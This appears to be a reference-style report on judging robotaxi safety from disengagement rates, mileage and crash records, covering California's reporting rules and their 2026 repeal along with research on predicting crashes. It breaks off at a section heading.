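# Disengagement rates and mileage records as predictors of autonomous vehicle safety

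## Robotaxis and the three records kept on them

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driving it. Companies have tested the technology on California's public roads under state permits since 2014, and robotaxis now carry passengers in more than a dozen American cities as well as in China and Dubai. Regulators, researchers and the companies have judged the safety of these cars mainly by three records: how often a person at the wheel had to take over during testing, how many miles the cars drove, and how often they crashed. Different bodies collect these records under different rules, and each record leaves out part of the driving. People have also used the records to predict how the cars would behave in new cities or future storms, which is much harder than describing past driving.

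### Level 4 driving and the people around it

SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation by numbered levels. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes Level 4 as automation that does all the driving within a specified set of conditions, with no human driver needed. The driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars do not qualify as Level 4. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2026) left them out of its draft definition of a test vehicle because they need a person's constant control or active monitoring to keep driving.

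The specified conditions make up the system's operational design domain, the places, roads, speeds and weather for which it was designed. In California the company defines this domain itself and certifies that its car can drive safely within it, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025). The DMV can revoke the permit of a company whose cars operate outside the domain. One Level 4 car might run only at night on slow, dry streets while another runs all day across a metropolitan area, so a good record in the first domain is weak evidence about safety in the second.

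During testing, a safety driver sits at the wheel and must take over when needed. In driverless operation, nobody is in the driver's seat, whether or not the car has passengers. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, calls these miles "rider-only", although many of them have no rider either. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) found from state data that 47.9% of the company's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 were empty.

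A driverless car that meets a confusing scene can contact remote assistance staff, who send it information or advice but do not steer it directly. By Hubbard's count, Waymo's cars stopped for such help 161,824 times in California that quarter, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. Waymo's driverless record therefore reflects both its software and its remote staff, and anyone who projects it forward has to assume that the staff will also keep up with demand.

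### From supervised tests to paid rides

A company usually enters a city by mapping its streets and then driving them with safety drivers. Waymo planned these steps for its first German city in August 2026, as Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported. If the supervised tests go well, a company removes the safety driver and later opens the cars to the public.

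California's DMV issues a separate permit for each stage of this sequence: testing with a safety driver, driverless testing, and commercial use, which requires a deployment permit. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues four permits, depending on whether the car has a safety driver and whether the company charges fares. Waymo received its first testing permit in 2014 but did not get approval for unrestricted paid service across San Francisco until 2023, the same year as its rival Cruise, which General Motors owned. Thirty-six companies held permits to test with a safety driver in June 2026, and only six had received one to test without, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

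Until 28 April 2026, California did not require a company to drive a set number of miles before advancing to the next phase. Under the rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the maker of an ordinary-sized car must complete 50,000 test miles at each phase. It must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use.

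When SFCTA surveyed the rules in September 2025, neither state agency had set a minimum standard of safety performance, and the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had set none for the software that does the driving. City officials and the public had to judge for themselves how safe the robotaxis were, mostly from the three records.

### Where robotaxis run now

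Waymo's service reached 14 American cities in September 2026, when it began letting in users in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. San Diego and Tampa opened to anyone with the app only on 14 October, along with San Antonio, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars that month. It wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to a Semafor report cited by Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. In California alone, its cars gave 1.53 million rides in September.

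The Chinese company Baidu runs a service called Apollo Go. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reported that by October it had reached 30 cities, with about 34 million automated kilometres in the third quarter and more than 390 million in total. Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) pointed out that the 30 range from places where it is only testing to places with full driverless service. The city count therefore makes the service look somewhat more established than it is. In Wuhan, once its showcase, Apollo Go suspended commercial rides after many cars stopped abnormally in late March 2026, and in November it was still preparing to restore them in stages.

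### Who counts what

A disengagement is a switch from automated to human driving during testing, started by the car or by the safety driver. California's legal definition covered only cases where the technology failed or where safety required the driver to take control immediately. Each company with a testing permit sent the DMV a yearly report of its automated miles, its disengagements and their causes. Dividing disengagements by miles gives the disengagement rate, which companies and journalists often invert to miles per disengagement. California dropped the reporting requirement in its April 2026 rules.

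Companies had to report disengagements during testing but not after deployment. Reported test miles in the state fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, which SFCTA says was probably because Waymo was moving its cars from testing into paid service. As a company succeeded and made that move, the disengagement reports covered less of its driving and left out the trips with paying passengers.

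Mileage has the weakest reporting rules of the three records, and no federal rule requires companies to report it. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, while other companies release little or nothing, which is why Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo. The utilities commission collects mileage from passenger services, but the companies asked for confidential treatment, and the first reports under its 2025 rules were heavily redacted. The published totals are also hard to compare, because Waymo's 271.3 million miles to June 2026 are all driverless, while Baidu reports automated kilometres from a service that still tests in some of its cities.

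Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes to the agency if the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. At first the order covered any physical contact. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold to something closer to what human drivers report to the police, so a drop in reports after that date may be due more to the higher threshold than to better driving. The utilities commission still counts any contact. By that measure, Waymo had 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles.

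Reporting duties towards the DMV and NHTSA depended on a company's permit until the new rules:

| Record | Testing permit, before April 2026 | Deployment permit, before April 2026 | Both permits, under the April 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | Yearly, to the DMV | None | None |
| Miles | Yearly, to the DMV | None | To the DMV |
| Crashes | To the DMV and NHTSA | To NHTSA | To the DMV and NHTSA |

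A crash count means little without a comparison, so researchers use a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers in the same area. Some first narrow the robotaxi reports to police-reportable crashes, those serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. Counting only those crashes, Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers.

### Three predictions

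That figure describes past driving. How well it predicts future driving depends on the kind of driving. The easiest case to predict is the same cars on the same streets next year. Driving in a new city or on a new type of road is harder to predict, and it is harder still to predict behaviour in rare situations that the fleet has met a handful of times or never.

A little arithmetic shows why these differ. Sort all of a fleet's driving into kinds of situation: a clear junction in daylight, a wet lane at night, a road crew waving traffic through. Let *p* be the share of miles that the fleet spends in each kind, which is its exposure, and let *r* be the failure rate there. The overall rate is then

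*R* = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + *p*₃*r*₃ + …

and so on through every situation the fleet has met. A published crash rate gives *R* and hides the terms that produced it.

If the streets and the software stay the same, the terms stay roughly the same, and the old *R* is a fair guide to the new one. A new city changes the shares and may add situations whose share used to be zero. Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles account for 89% of Waymo's published driverless miles, and Austin and Atlanta account for the rest. The company notes that none of the cities in its crash comparison has appreciable snowfall. About two months after the last of those miles, it opened in Denver, where it snows. The comparison also covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical test. These figures therefore provide no evidence about whether the cars will do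 well or badly in snow or at freeway speed.

Software updates can change the other half of each term, *r*. If an update works as intended, most values of *r* will fall, though not necessarily all of them. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that smaller batches would weaken the statistics and that recent miles make up most of the total anyway. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the service has so far had fewer crashes than human drivers would have had. It is less useful for deciding whether next month's release is fit to drive, and Waymo itself bases that decision on its safety case and on tests of each candidate release.

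In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its automation shutting down. According to the California State Assembly's paper, the cause was a tiny rounding discrepancy in the car's calculations, which a diagnostic function could misread as an error in the car's location. Pony.ai's earlier miles had not revealed this rare fault, and after the company corrected the code, those miles reflected an older version of the software.

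A hypothetical fleet shows the problem with averages. Suppose it drives 10 million miles in a year, and one mile in every million runs through dust thick enough to hide the lane markings. The cars crash twice per million miles in ordinary driving, but they crash in nine of every ten miles they drive through dust.

| Situation | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 9,999,990 | 20 | 2.0 |
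| Thick dust | 10 | 9 | 900,000 |
| All driving | 10,000,000 | 29 | 2.9 |

If human drivers in the area crash five times per million miles, the fleet's overall rate is 42% better, and a city could reasonably welcome the cars for that reason. But the overall rate doesn't show how the cars compare with human drivers in dust. If people mostly pull over when the dust comes, and crash in only one dusty mile in ten, the robotaxis are nine times worse in those conditions. The share of dusty miles will also change. In a stormy season it might rise to one mile in 10,000, and the same cars with the same software would then crash about 92 times per million miles. Bad weather affects a whole fleet at once, as do several of the situations behind Waymo's 2026 recalls.

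Such a failure is harder to spot in the average rate of a common event than in that of a rare one. A situation that makes up one mile in a million can add at most about one crash per million miles, which is easy to miss among minor collisions. Serious injuries are much rarer. Waymo puts the human benchmark at 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so if every dusty mile ended in a serious injury, the fleet's rate would be almost five times the benchmark, and people would soon notice.

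A fleet's record can show how its cars handle a rare hazard, such as a dust storm, only if the fleet encounters one. California now requires 50,000 miles of driving at each phase of testing. If one mile in a million involves such a hazard, and these miles occur independently of one another, a company that drives 50,000 miles has about a 95% chance of encountering none. Because storms come in clusters, the actual chance is even higher.

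## How California counted disengagements, and why it stopped

California's DMV introduced disengagement reports in 2014, amended the requirement in 2018 and repealed it in April 2026. Each winter it published the companies' figures, and the press ranked the companies by them. After the 2020 figures came out, Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, called Cruise and Waymo "the leaders in the clubhouse". The DMV advised against such rankings, explaining in its last announcement of the figures, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies.

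### One takeover and its paperwork

Suppose that in December 2024 a test car in San Francisco comes up behind a double-parked van, slows, and begins to pull out in front of an oncoming bus. The safety driver takes the wheel, and there is no collision. The driver then steers around the van, switches the automation back on and continues the shift.

Under section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement counted only if a failure was detected or safety required an immediate takeover. For driverless test cars, any shutdown of the automation required for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public counted.

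The takeover beside the van did not follow a detected failure, so it counted only if safety required it. The driver evidently thought it did, but the rule did not say who should decide. In practice, each company determined for itself what a disengagement was, as the trade publication The Robot Report noted about the 2023 figures. Its engineers could run the car's recordings through a simulator to see what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. If the simulated car braked for the bus, the company could conclude that the takeover had not been necessary for safety and leave it out. The DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed ending this practice. Companies would have had to report a takeover even if a later simulation showed that it had been unnecessary.

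A company that did count the takeover filled in an entry giving the kind of road, whether a driver was aboard, whether the car could run without one, what caused the takeover, and who ended the automated driving: the car, the driver, a remote operator or a passenger. Separately, the company listed the miles each car drove in automated mode each month. It did not have to give the car's speed, its software version or an estimate of how close the car came to the bus.

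Disengagement data could be more than a year old by the time the public saw it. The reporting year ran from December to November, companies filed by 1 January, and the DMV usually published the results within two months. The DMV published disengagements from December 2024 on 20 February 2026, about 14 months later, by which time the companies had probably replaced the software involved. Data from newcomers could take longer, because a company's first report covered the period from the date of its permit to the end of November in the following year. Uber, for example, owed no report until January 2019.

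The DMV enforced the requirement to file reports. When Pegasus Technology Holdings submitted nothing for 2023, the agency said it was suspending the company's permit. But a Verge article about the 2018 reports, reposted on the site techyes, noted that there was no standard process for reporting and no way to verify the data.

The rule required companies to describe each cause in language a non-technical person could understand. Waymo's labels in an early report included "unwanted maneuvers", "perception discrepancies" and "recklessly behaving road user", according to another Verge article on techyes. Readers can learn little about the danger from these labels. A perception discrepancy might mean that the car failed to see a child or that it mistook a plastic bag for a rock. One company might list the takeover beside the van as an unwanted maneuver, while another might call it a perception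 problem if its engineers traced the mistake to a misjudged distance to the bus.

Researchers who wanted to compare causes had to sort this text themselves. Zhang, Yang and Zhou built a language-processing pipeline to do this in 2021. *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (2025) cites their work among several studies of disengagements. Sorting can make the labels more consistent, but it cannot recover what the companies never reported, such as whether the car would have hit the bus.

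The reports also did not break mileage down by road type or driving conditions. Companies gave the type of road for each disengagement, but only a monthly total of miles for each car. Readers could count a company's disengagements on freeways but could not calculate the rate per freeway mile, and the same was true of rain and roadworks. A forecast for a new city needs the rate for each kind of driving, but the reports gave only an overall rate.

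### The driving outside the reports

The final report covered more than 9 million test miles between 1 December 2024 and 30 November 2025. It excluded private roads, other states, simulation and any automation below SAE's Level 3, the lowest level that California treats as autonomous. Some companies' work fell entirely within these exclusions. The Robot Report found that BMW, Ford, Honda, Tesla, Volkswagen and two others held permits but did no automated testing on California's public roads in the 2017 reporting year, although some were testing on closed courses or in other states and countries. Tesla reported no automated miles for 2018 either, saying that it was collecting data from customers' cars instead.

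Paid driverless service was a larger omission. Waymo's 3.35 million test miles in California for the 2025 reporting year excluded all miles its cars drove under its deployment permit. The data therefore missed the driving that Waymo considered ready for passengers and were weighted towards whatever it was still working on.

Extending the rule to this service would have needed some thought, since a driverless taxi has no safety driver to take over. A 2024 bill in the California Legislature would have required companies to report disengagements in both testing and deployment from July 2025. In October 2024, San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2024), welcomed a DMV draft that would have made disengagement reports monthly and added reporting duties for deployed cars. When the DMV issued its last figures, companies still did not have to report disengagements in deployment.

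Test mileage fell in 2024, when Waymo was moving cars into paid service. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports 4,498,066 test miles for that year, only 552,895 of them driverless. A year later the total was back above 9 million. The fall and the recovery do not measure how much automated driving took place in the state.

### What the figures showed

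Waymo's figures are the most useful series, because it tested on a large scale for so long. Each year below ends in November.

| Reporting year | Waymo's test miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.26 million | 0.09 | 11,000 |
| 2019 | 1.45 million | 0.076 | 13,200 |
| 2020 | 0.63 million | 0.033 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | 2.3 million | 0.126 | 7,900 |
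| 2025 | 3.35 million | 0.052 | 19,234 |

Automotive Fleet reported that Waymo had the fewest disengagements per mile of any company in 2018. Waymo's rate fell for the next two years, almost quadrupled in 2021, and by 2025 was back between its 2019 and 2020 levels. Extrapolating from the 2018 to 2020 rates would have greatly underestimated the 2021 rate.

Headlines most often use miles per disengagement, which exaggerates changes when disengagements are rare. Between 2019 and 2020 this figure rose by almost 17,000 miles. The improvement was real, but it looks less dramatic when measured as disengagements per 100,000 miles, which fell from 7.6 to 3.3.

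For the latest year, Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles* compared three companies with robotaxi plans or services:

| Company, 2025 | Test miles | Disengagements | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 0.016 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 0.052 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 1.55 | 646 |

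Zoox, a robotaxi developer, reported three times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo. But its figure is based on only 20 disengagements, so it would be uncertain even if there were no doubt about what Zoox chose to count. If disengagements occur independently and at a constant rate, 20 in 1.2 million miles is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true average of about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement.

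Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, was using the figures to oppose a ballot measure from Uber, which plans to offer rides in cars that run on Nuro's technology. The group's headline treats an average as a limit. Nuro's test cars averaged 646 miles between disengagements, but on the same assumption of a constant rate, about a third of the intervals would have been longer than 700 miles. The group made a stronger point when it said that Nuro had got worse, with the average down from 2,044 miles in 2024.

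Nuro's earlier history makes that drop harder to interpret. In 2019, while developing a delivery service, Nuro drove 2,022 miles per disengagement, according to a Verge article reposted on thevergetoday. The figure was almost the same five years later, then fell by two-thirds in one year as the company prepared for robotaxis. The totals are consistent with the software getting worse or with Nuro giving it a harder job.

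The reports probably did track progress over longer periods and larger differences. In the 2017 reporting year, Zoox went 160 miles per disengagement, while Mercedes had a disengagement almost every mile. Zoox reached about 2,000 miles in 2018 and 60,682 in 2025. Only extraordinarily lenient reporting could produce a 380-fold improvement like Zoox's without any progress in the driving. Leniency could much more easily produce a two- or threefold difference, the size of most gaps that journalists wrote about.

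### Moving the number without changing safety

The simplest way for a company to improve its disengagement rate without improving its cars is to change where they drive. For example, a fleet might average one disengagement every 2,000 miles on city streets and one every 20,000 miles in the suburbs. If it drives 80,000 miles in the city and 20,000 in the suburbs, it will have about 41 disengagements, or one every 2,400 miles. If it swaps the two mileages, it will have about 14, or one every 7,100 miles. The company could then claim that its cars had become nearly three times better, even though their software had not changed.

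Companies chose different roads for testing. Cruise tested in San Francisco and explained that "by doing so we get better faster", according to The Robot Report's coverage of the 2017 figures. That is a sensible way to develop a car, but it would have hurt Cruise in any comparison with a company testing on wide suburban roads.

A change in reporting policy has the same effect. In the first version of the imaginary fleet, suppose the company starts simulating each takeover and leaves out of its reports the half it judges unnecessary. Its reported disengagement rate falls by half. A company that candidly reports every precautionary takeover looks worse than it would if it left some out.

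A company's instructions to its safety drivers also affect the disengagement rate. Drivers who take over at the first sign of doubt will often interrupt a car that would have coped. If the company tells them to wait, the car will handle more of these situations by itself and the published rate will fall. But testing will become more dangerous, because the drivers will have less time to prevent a crash when the car does not cope.

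A company's rate can also get worse for a good reason, when it tests immature technology on the road to find faults. Waymo had 21 disengagements in 2020 and 292 in 2021. At the 2020 rate, its higher 2021 mileage would have produced only about 77, so chance and additional driving cannot explain the rise. Waymo said it had introduced a new vehicle, according to a Verge article on techyes. If so, the worst rate in the table above is a poor guide to the cars Waymo considered ready for service. A company worried about its ranking could have kept those disengagements out of its California rate by testing the new vehicle in another state.

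These effects make the rate a poor guide to how well a company's cars drive compared with the previous year's or a rival's. Researchers have separately tested whether the rate was still related to later crashes.

### Critics and defenders

Waymo and Cruise objected to the tables, although they had led them for years. In January 2020 Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, published an essay, *The Disengagement Myth*, rejecting the idea that the figures showed whether a car was ready for commercial service. The following month, Waymo argued that the measure gave no relevant insight into its system's abilities and did not distinguish the company from its competitors.

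Waymo had viewed the number more favorably a year earlier. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) cites a Waymo blog post announcing that the company had improved from 5,600 miles per disengagement to 11,000. It also calls disengagements a "messy statistic" because different teams reported different things. The changes in Waymo's own figures support its later argument rather well, despite its earlier enthusiasm.

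Defenders of the reports could answer that the public had nothing better. Claims Journal (2020), an insurance news site, noted in its coverage of the companies' criticism that these were still the only standardised figures on the technology available to the American public. Starting in 2021, federal crash reports supplied some of the missing information. But a safety driver's job is to prevent crashes, so a test fleet can have a clean crash record even if its drivers have to intervene several times a day, and the disengagement reports were the only regular public record of those interventions.

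Local officials wanted to keep that record. In June 2025 comments on the DMV's draft rules, SFCTA (2025) asked the state to set minimum safety metrics, including rates of disengagements, collisions, injuries, deaths and immobilised vehicles. It argued for using several measures together, which is easier to defend than ranking companies by disengagements alone.

### The repeal

At that point the DMV was planning to expand the reports. Its April 2025 draft would have made them monthly and given companies standard categories. One category covered any takeover the safety driver considered appropriate, which would have removed the argument over whether safety had required it. The draft exempted only planned tests and cars that had reached the edge of their permitted area. The DMV said it used the reports to discuss problems with the companies and would also use them when a company applied to test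 without a driver.

The companies objected, and the DMV summarised their comments in its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, argued that disengagements were not reliable indicators of safety. Nuro asked the DMV to abolish the reports and warned that the wider definition would leave both the companies and the DMV with too much low-value data. Others asked for smaller changes. Mobileye, which makes driving technology, wanted quarterly reports instead of monthly ones, and the truck developer Waabi wanted the reports limited to driving in California. Nuro had an interest in the outcome, given its own figures that year, but companies with less at stake made similar complaints.

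By December 2025 the DMV had changed its mind. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, it described the industry as "collectively opposed" to expanding the reports and accepted the recommendation to remove them. The companies had argued that, with more driving experience, they could now rely on more direct indicators of safety, measured against human drivers.

San Francisco's transportation agency did not necessarily oppose dropping disengagements, but it thought the category chosen to replace them, system failure, might be even worse because it appeared to be "entirely subjective" (SFMTA, 2025). It was also concerned about a move away from the DMV's tradition of publishing data that independent researchers could use, and it complained that two weeks was too short a time to comment on the revised rules.

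When the DMV adopted the rules in April 2026, it gave its final reasons for removing disengagement reporting. It wrote that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It accepted the industry's argument that safety drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons unrelated to system failures. It also agreed that disengagements overlapped with two other measures, system failures and immobilised vehicles, and had the weakest connection with safety of the three.

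Part of this reasoning does not fit the rule that the DMV was repealing. The agency described the rule as covering any deactivation of automated mode, including precautionary and routine ones, but Section 227.50 covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. The description is closer to the DMV's own 2025 draft, which was also the subject of several of the companies' complaints. The state could have dropped the proposed expansion and kept the old reports.

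There was still a good case against keeping the reports as they were. The narrow wording had let each company decide what safety required, and after more than a decade the DMV had no figures it would recommend for comparisons. A better rule would have defined a necessary takeover in a way an outsider could check. The draft avoided that problem by counting nearly everything, which the companies found intolerable.

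The repeal took effect on 28 April 2026. The DMV gave companies 120 days to prepare for the new reports on system failures and immobilised vehicles. *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a DMV memo to the industry, set 26 August as the start of monthly reporting and 30 September as the deadline for the first quarterly reports. Under the old rule, companies would have had until January 2027 to report disengagements that happened from 1 December 2025 onward. The repeal removed that requirement, so the public record of disengagements in California ends on 30 November 2025.

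## Whether disengagement rates foretold crashes

If disengagement rates predicted safety, companies with low rates would later have crashed less often than companies with high rates. No published study appears to test this, and California's data would barely support one. Researchers have used the reports for more modest analyses, such as counting how often a crash followed a disengagement and projecting future disengagement rates. Waymo's engineers, who have recordings that outsiders lack, have also simulated what would have happened if the safety driver had not intervened.

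### Crashes and takeovers in the same reports

In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018) examined reports on 144 cars tested in California between 2014 and 2017. The cars drove 1,116,605 automated miles and had 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. Disengagements per mile fell as the companies' total mileage grew, but by less than the manufacturers had aimed for. The cars had about 38 accidents per million miles, a rate that Banerjee and colleagues judged 15 to 4,000 times worse than that of human drivers. This comparison disadvantages the cars because California required companies to report even slight collisions, many of which are missing from the statistics on human drivers.

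*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) cites two figures from this period for how often disengagements led to crashes, 0.8% from Banerjee's team and one in 178 from a study by Favarò and colleagues. The 0.8% looks too high. It matches the result of dividing all 42 accidents by all 5,328 disengagements, but only 23% of the accidents involved a disengagement. Counting only those leaves about ten accidents, or roughly one for every 550 disengagements. The figure of one in 178 may have the same flaw.

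Song and colleagues then went through the 233 crash reports that companies filed by the end of 2019. In 168 of these crashes, the car had been driving itself until the collision or until a disengagement just before it. The researchers coded each account as a sequence of events, such as "test car stops" followed by "other car hits test car", and matched the crashes to the disengagement reports.

A disengagement appeared in 41 of the 168 chains, and in 68% of those cases the collision was the next event. Nineteen of the disengagements were precautions by the safety driver and 16 were reactions to a reckless road user. Three followed unwanted movements by the car, two were planned, and one was an operator's error. Song's team attributed none of them to a fault in perception, hardware or software, although something must have caused the three unwanted movements. Most of these disengagements came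 too late to serve as warnings, because the driver or the car was reacting to a crash that was already developing. Companies had also left some of them out of their disengagement reports, including some that ended in a collision.

The other 127 crashes involved no disengagement. Of all 168 crashes, 62% were rear-end collisions, and in 92% another road user hit the test car. Disengagement counts are of little use in predicting such crashes, unless the braking that surprises the driver behind also leads the safety driver to disengage the system.

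### Eight companies and 168 crashes

To test prediction across companies, a researcher would need disengagement rates from one period and crash rates from the next, for enough companies to reveal a pattern. The totals that Song and colleagues compiled for 2015 to 2019 are much too thin for this:

| Company | Test miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,122,878 | 63 | 15 |
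| Cruise | 1,420,360 | 95 | 67 |
| Pony.ai | 192,642 | 2 | 10 |
| Zoox | 100,023 | 4 | 40 |
| Apple | 88,283 | 1 | 11 |
| Lyft | 42,931 | 1 | 23 |
| Uber | 26,899 | 1 | 37 |
| WeRide | 19,067 | 1 | 52 |

Waymo and Cruise account for 158 of the crashes. Four companies had one crash each, which is almost no basis for estimating a rate. Apple's single crash is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate anywhere from 0.3 to 63 crashes per million miles. The table also omits every company that had no crashes, which would be the most interesting companies in a test of whether disengagement rates predict crashes.

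The rough comparisons the table allows give little sign that disengagement rates predicted crashes. Cruise and Waymo both led the disengagement rankings, yet Cruise had the highest crash rate of the eight, more than four times Waymo's. Cruise's testing in San Francisco probably explains much of that gap. Apple and Uber had very high disengagement rates. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, dropped both companies from their data because their reports repeated the same information hundreds of thousands of times. The two had driven about 115,000 miles between them, so they must have reported more than one disengagement per mile, while Waymo went thousands of miles between disengagements. Despite this enormous difference, their combined crash rate was 17 per million miles, close to Waymo's 15, though a rate based on two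 crashes proves very little.

That may be because safety drivers prevent many of the crashes that a bad car would otherwise have. A fair test would use crashes that happened after companies removed their safety drivers, but too few companies have done so for a pattern to show.

Raw totals are a poor test of whether disengagements predict crashes. Several of the studies that Song and colleagues reviewed found that both accumulate with mileage, so the totals will rise together even if the two rates are unrelated. Rates pooled across companies are also hard to interpret. According to *Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023), the companies' combined accident rate tripled between 2017 and 2018, to 49 per million miles. Waymo roughly halved its disengagement rate over the same period. A larger share of driving in dense city traffic could have raised the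 combined accident rate even if no company's cars had got worse.

Later statistical work has been more refined but has not filled this gap. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) models disengagements in the records of Waymo, Cruise, Pony.ai and Zoox from December 2017 to November 2019. Even a good fit would not show whether those disengagements had any connection with crashes.

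### The safety driver's part in the number

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) accept that many disengagements are near misses and that engineers can learn a great deal from them. But they give two arguments against treating the disengagement rate as a measure of safety.

They first argue that the rate mixes the car's failures with the driver's judgement. Sometimes the car detects a fault or a danger and hands over control, and sometimes it detects nothing but the driver decides to step in. Drivers may do so needlessly, because they doubt that the car can handle an unfamiliar traffic pattern or because the ride is uncomfortable, and this raises the rate although nobody was in danger. Drivers also miss real dangers. If a car drifts towards a cyclist and neither the software nor the driver notices, the cyclist may happen to turn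 off in time, and the company will have nothing to report.

Zhao and colleagues expect this noise to change as the software improves, which would make it harder for a company to compare one year with the next. A driver who has watched the car drive faultlessly for months is likely to pay less attention and to assume that the car has seen the hazard. The disengagement rate can then fall both because the car needs less help and because the driver is slower to intervene. Studies reviewed by Song and colleagues found that drivers in the 2015 to 2017 reports took an average of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds to take control after an alert. Researchers expected this time to lengthen as drivers came to trust the cars.

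It is unclear what share of disengagements drivers started. Zhang and colleagues put it above 80%, based on 14,282 reports from 2014 to 2020, while an earlier study by Boggs and colleagues, which Song's team cites, found 25% in its sample. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a guide to safety arguments for the British defence laboratory Dstl, point out that a software update can also change the threshold at which the car hands over.

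The relation between takeovers and crashes is easier to see in symbols. Let *d* be the number of disengagements per mile, *q* the share of them that would have ended in a collision without the driver, and *m* the number of collisions per mile that occur without a takeover to prevent them. With no safety driver, the car's collision rate would be roughly

*C* = *d* × *q* + *m*

California's reports gave the rate of disengagements. Forecasting crashes from that rate would also require knowing what share of disengagements prevented a crash, which false alarms lower, and how often dangers that no one notices lead to crashes.

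### Forecasting the next disengagement

Zhao's group had used software reliability growth models, developed for conventional programs, to show that *d*, at least, is fairly predictable. These models assume that each failure exposes a fault, that programmers try to fix it, and that the gaps between failures therefore tend to grow. They estimate the next gap from the previous ones.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applied eight such models to Waymo's 528 disengagements over 51 months of testing, ending in late 2018. The public data gave only monthly totals, so the researchers placed each month's disengagements at random points within that month's miles, and repeated this to see how much the placement affected the results. After each disengagement, the models used only the earlier data to predict the median distance to the next one, and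 the researchers could then check every prediction against the record.

Most of the models did poorly at first, with some consistently too optimistic and others too pessimistic. The group recalibrated them by adjusting each model's predictions based on its past errors, which removed much of the bias from most models. They then compared the models' accuracy by how much probability each had assigned to the distance the cars went on to drive. After the 400th disengagement, four recalibrated models were about equally accurate, and each predicted a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

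That forecast held up well for a while. If disengagements occur at random and at a constant rate, the median gap is 0.69 times the average, so the forecast implies an average of about 10,000 to 11,500 miles. Waymo reported 11,000 miles per disengagement for 2018 and 13,200 for 2019. In 2021, after it introduced a new vehicle, its average dropped to 7,900, which no one could have predicted from the earlier figures alone.

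Zhao and colleagues' second argument concerns this kind of break. A falling trend summarises a series of past software versions and does not guarantee that each update was an improvement. If the latest update made the car more dangerous, the model's forecast will not change until the next failure, which will come surprisingly early. Safety depends on the version now on the road, and a record of earlier versions cannot give high confidence in a prediction about it. Machine learning adds to the problem because engineers have difficulty explaining what retraining has changed. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that each software version needs some road testing of its own.

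Zhao's group still recommends growth models for planning, for instance to estimate how many takeovers a test programme should expect. Using them in a safety claim would be much harder, because a company would first have to remove the false alarms from its logs and add the dangers everyone missed. It would also need a sound argument that every update makes the car safer, which the group thinks may be impossible.

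Even a perfect forecast of the disengagement rate *d* does not determine *q*, the share of disengagements that would have ended in a collision. Suppose ten of a fleet's 100 disengagements per million miles would have ended in a collision, and a model correctly predicts that an update will cut the total to 50. If the update only stops needless takeovers, all ten dangerous cases remain. The disengagement rate halves but *q* doubles from 10% to 20%, so the car is as dangerous as before.

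### Simulating the collisions that drivers prevented

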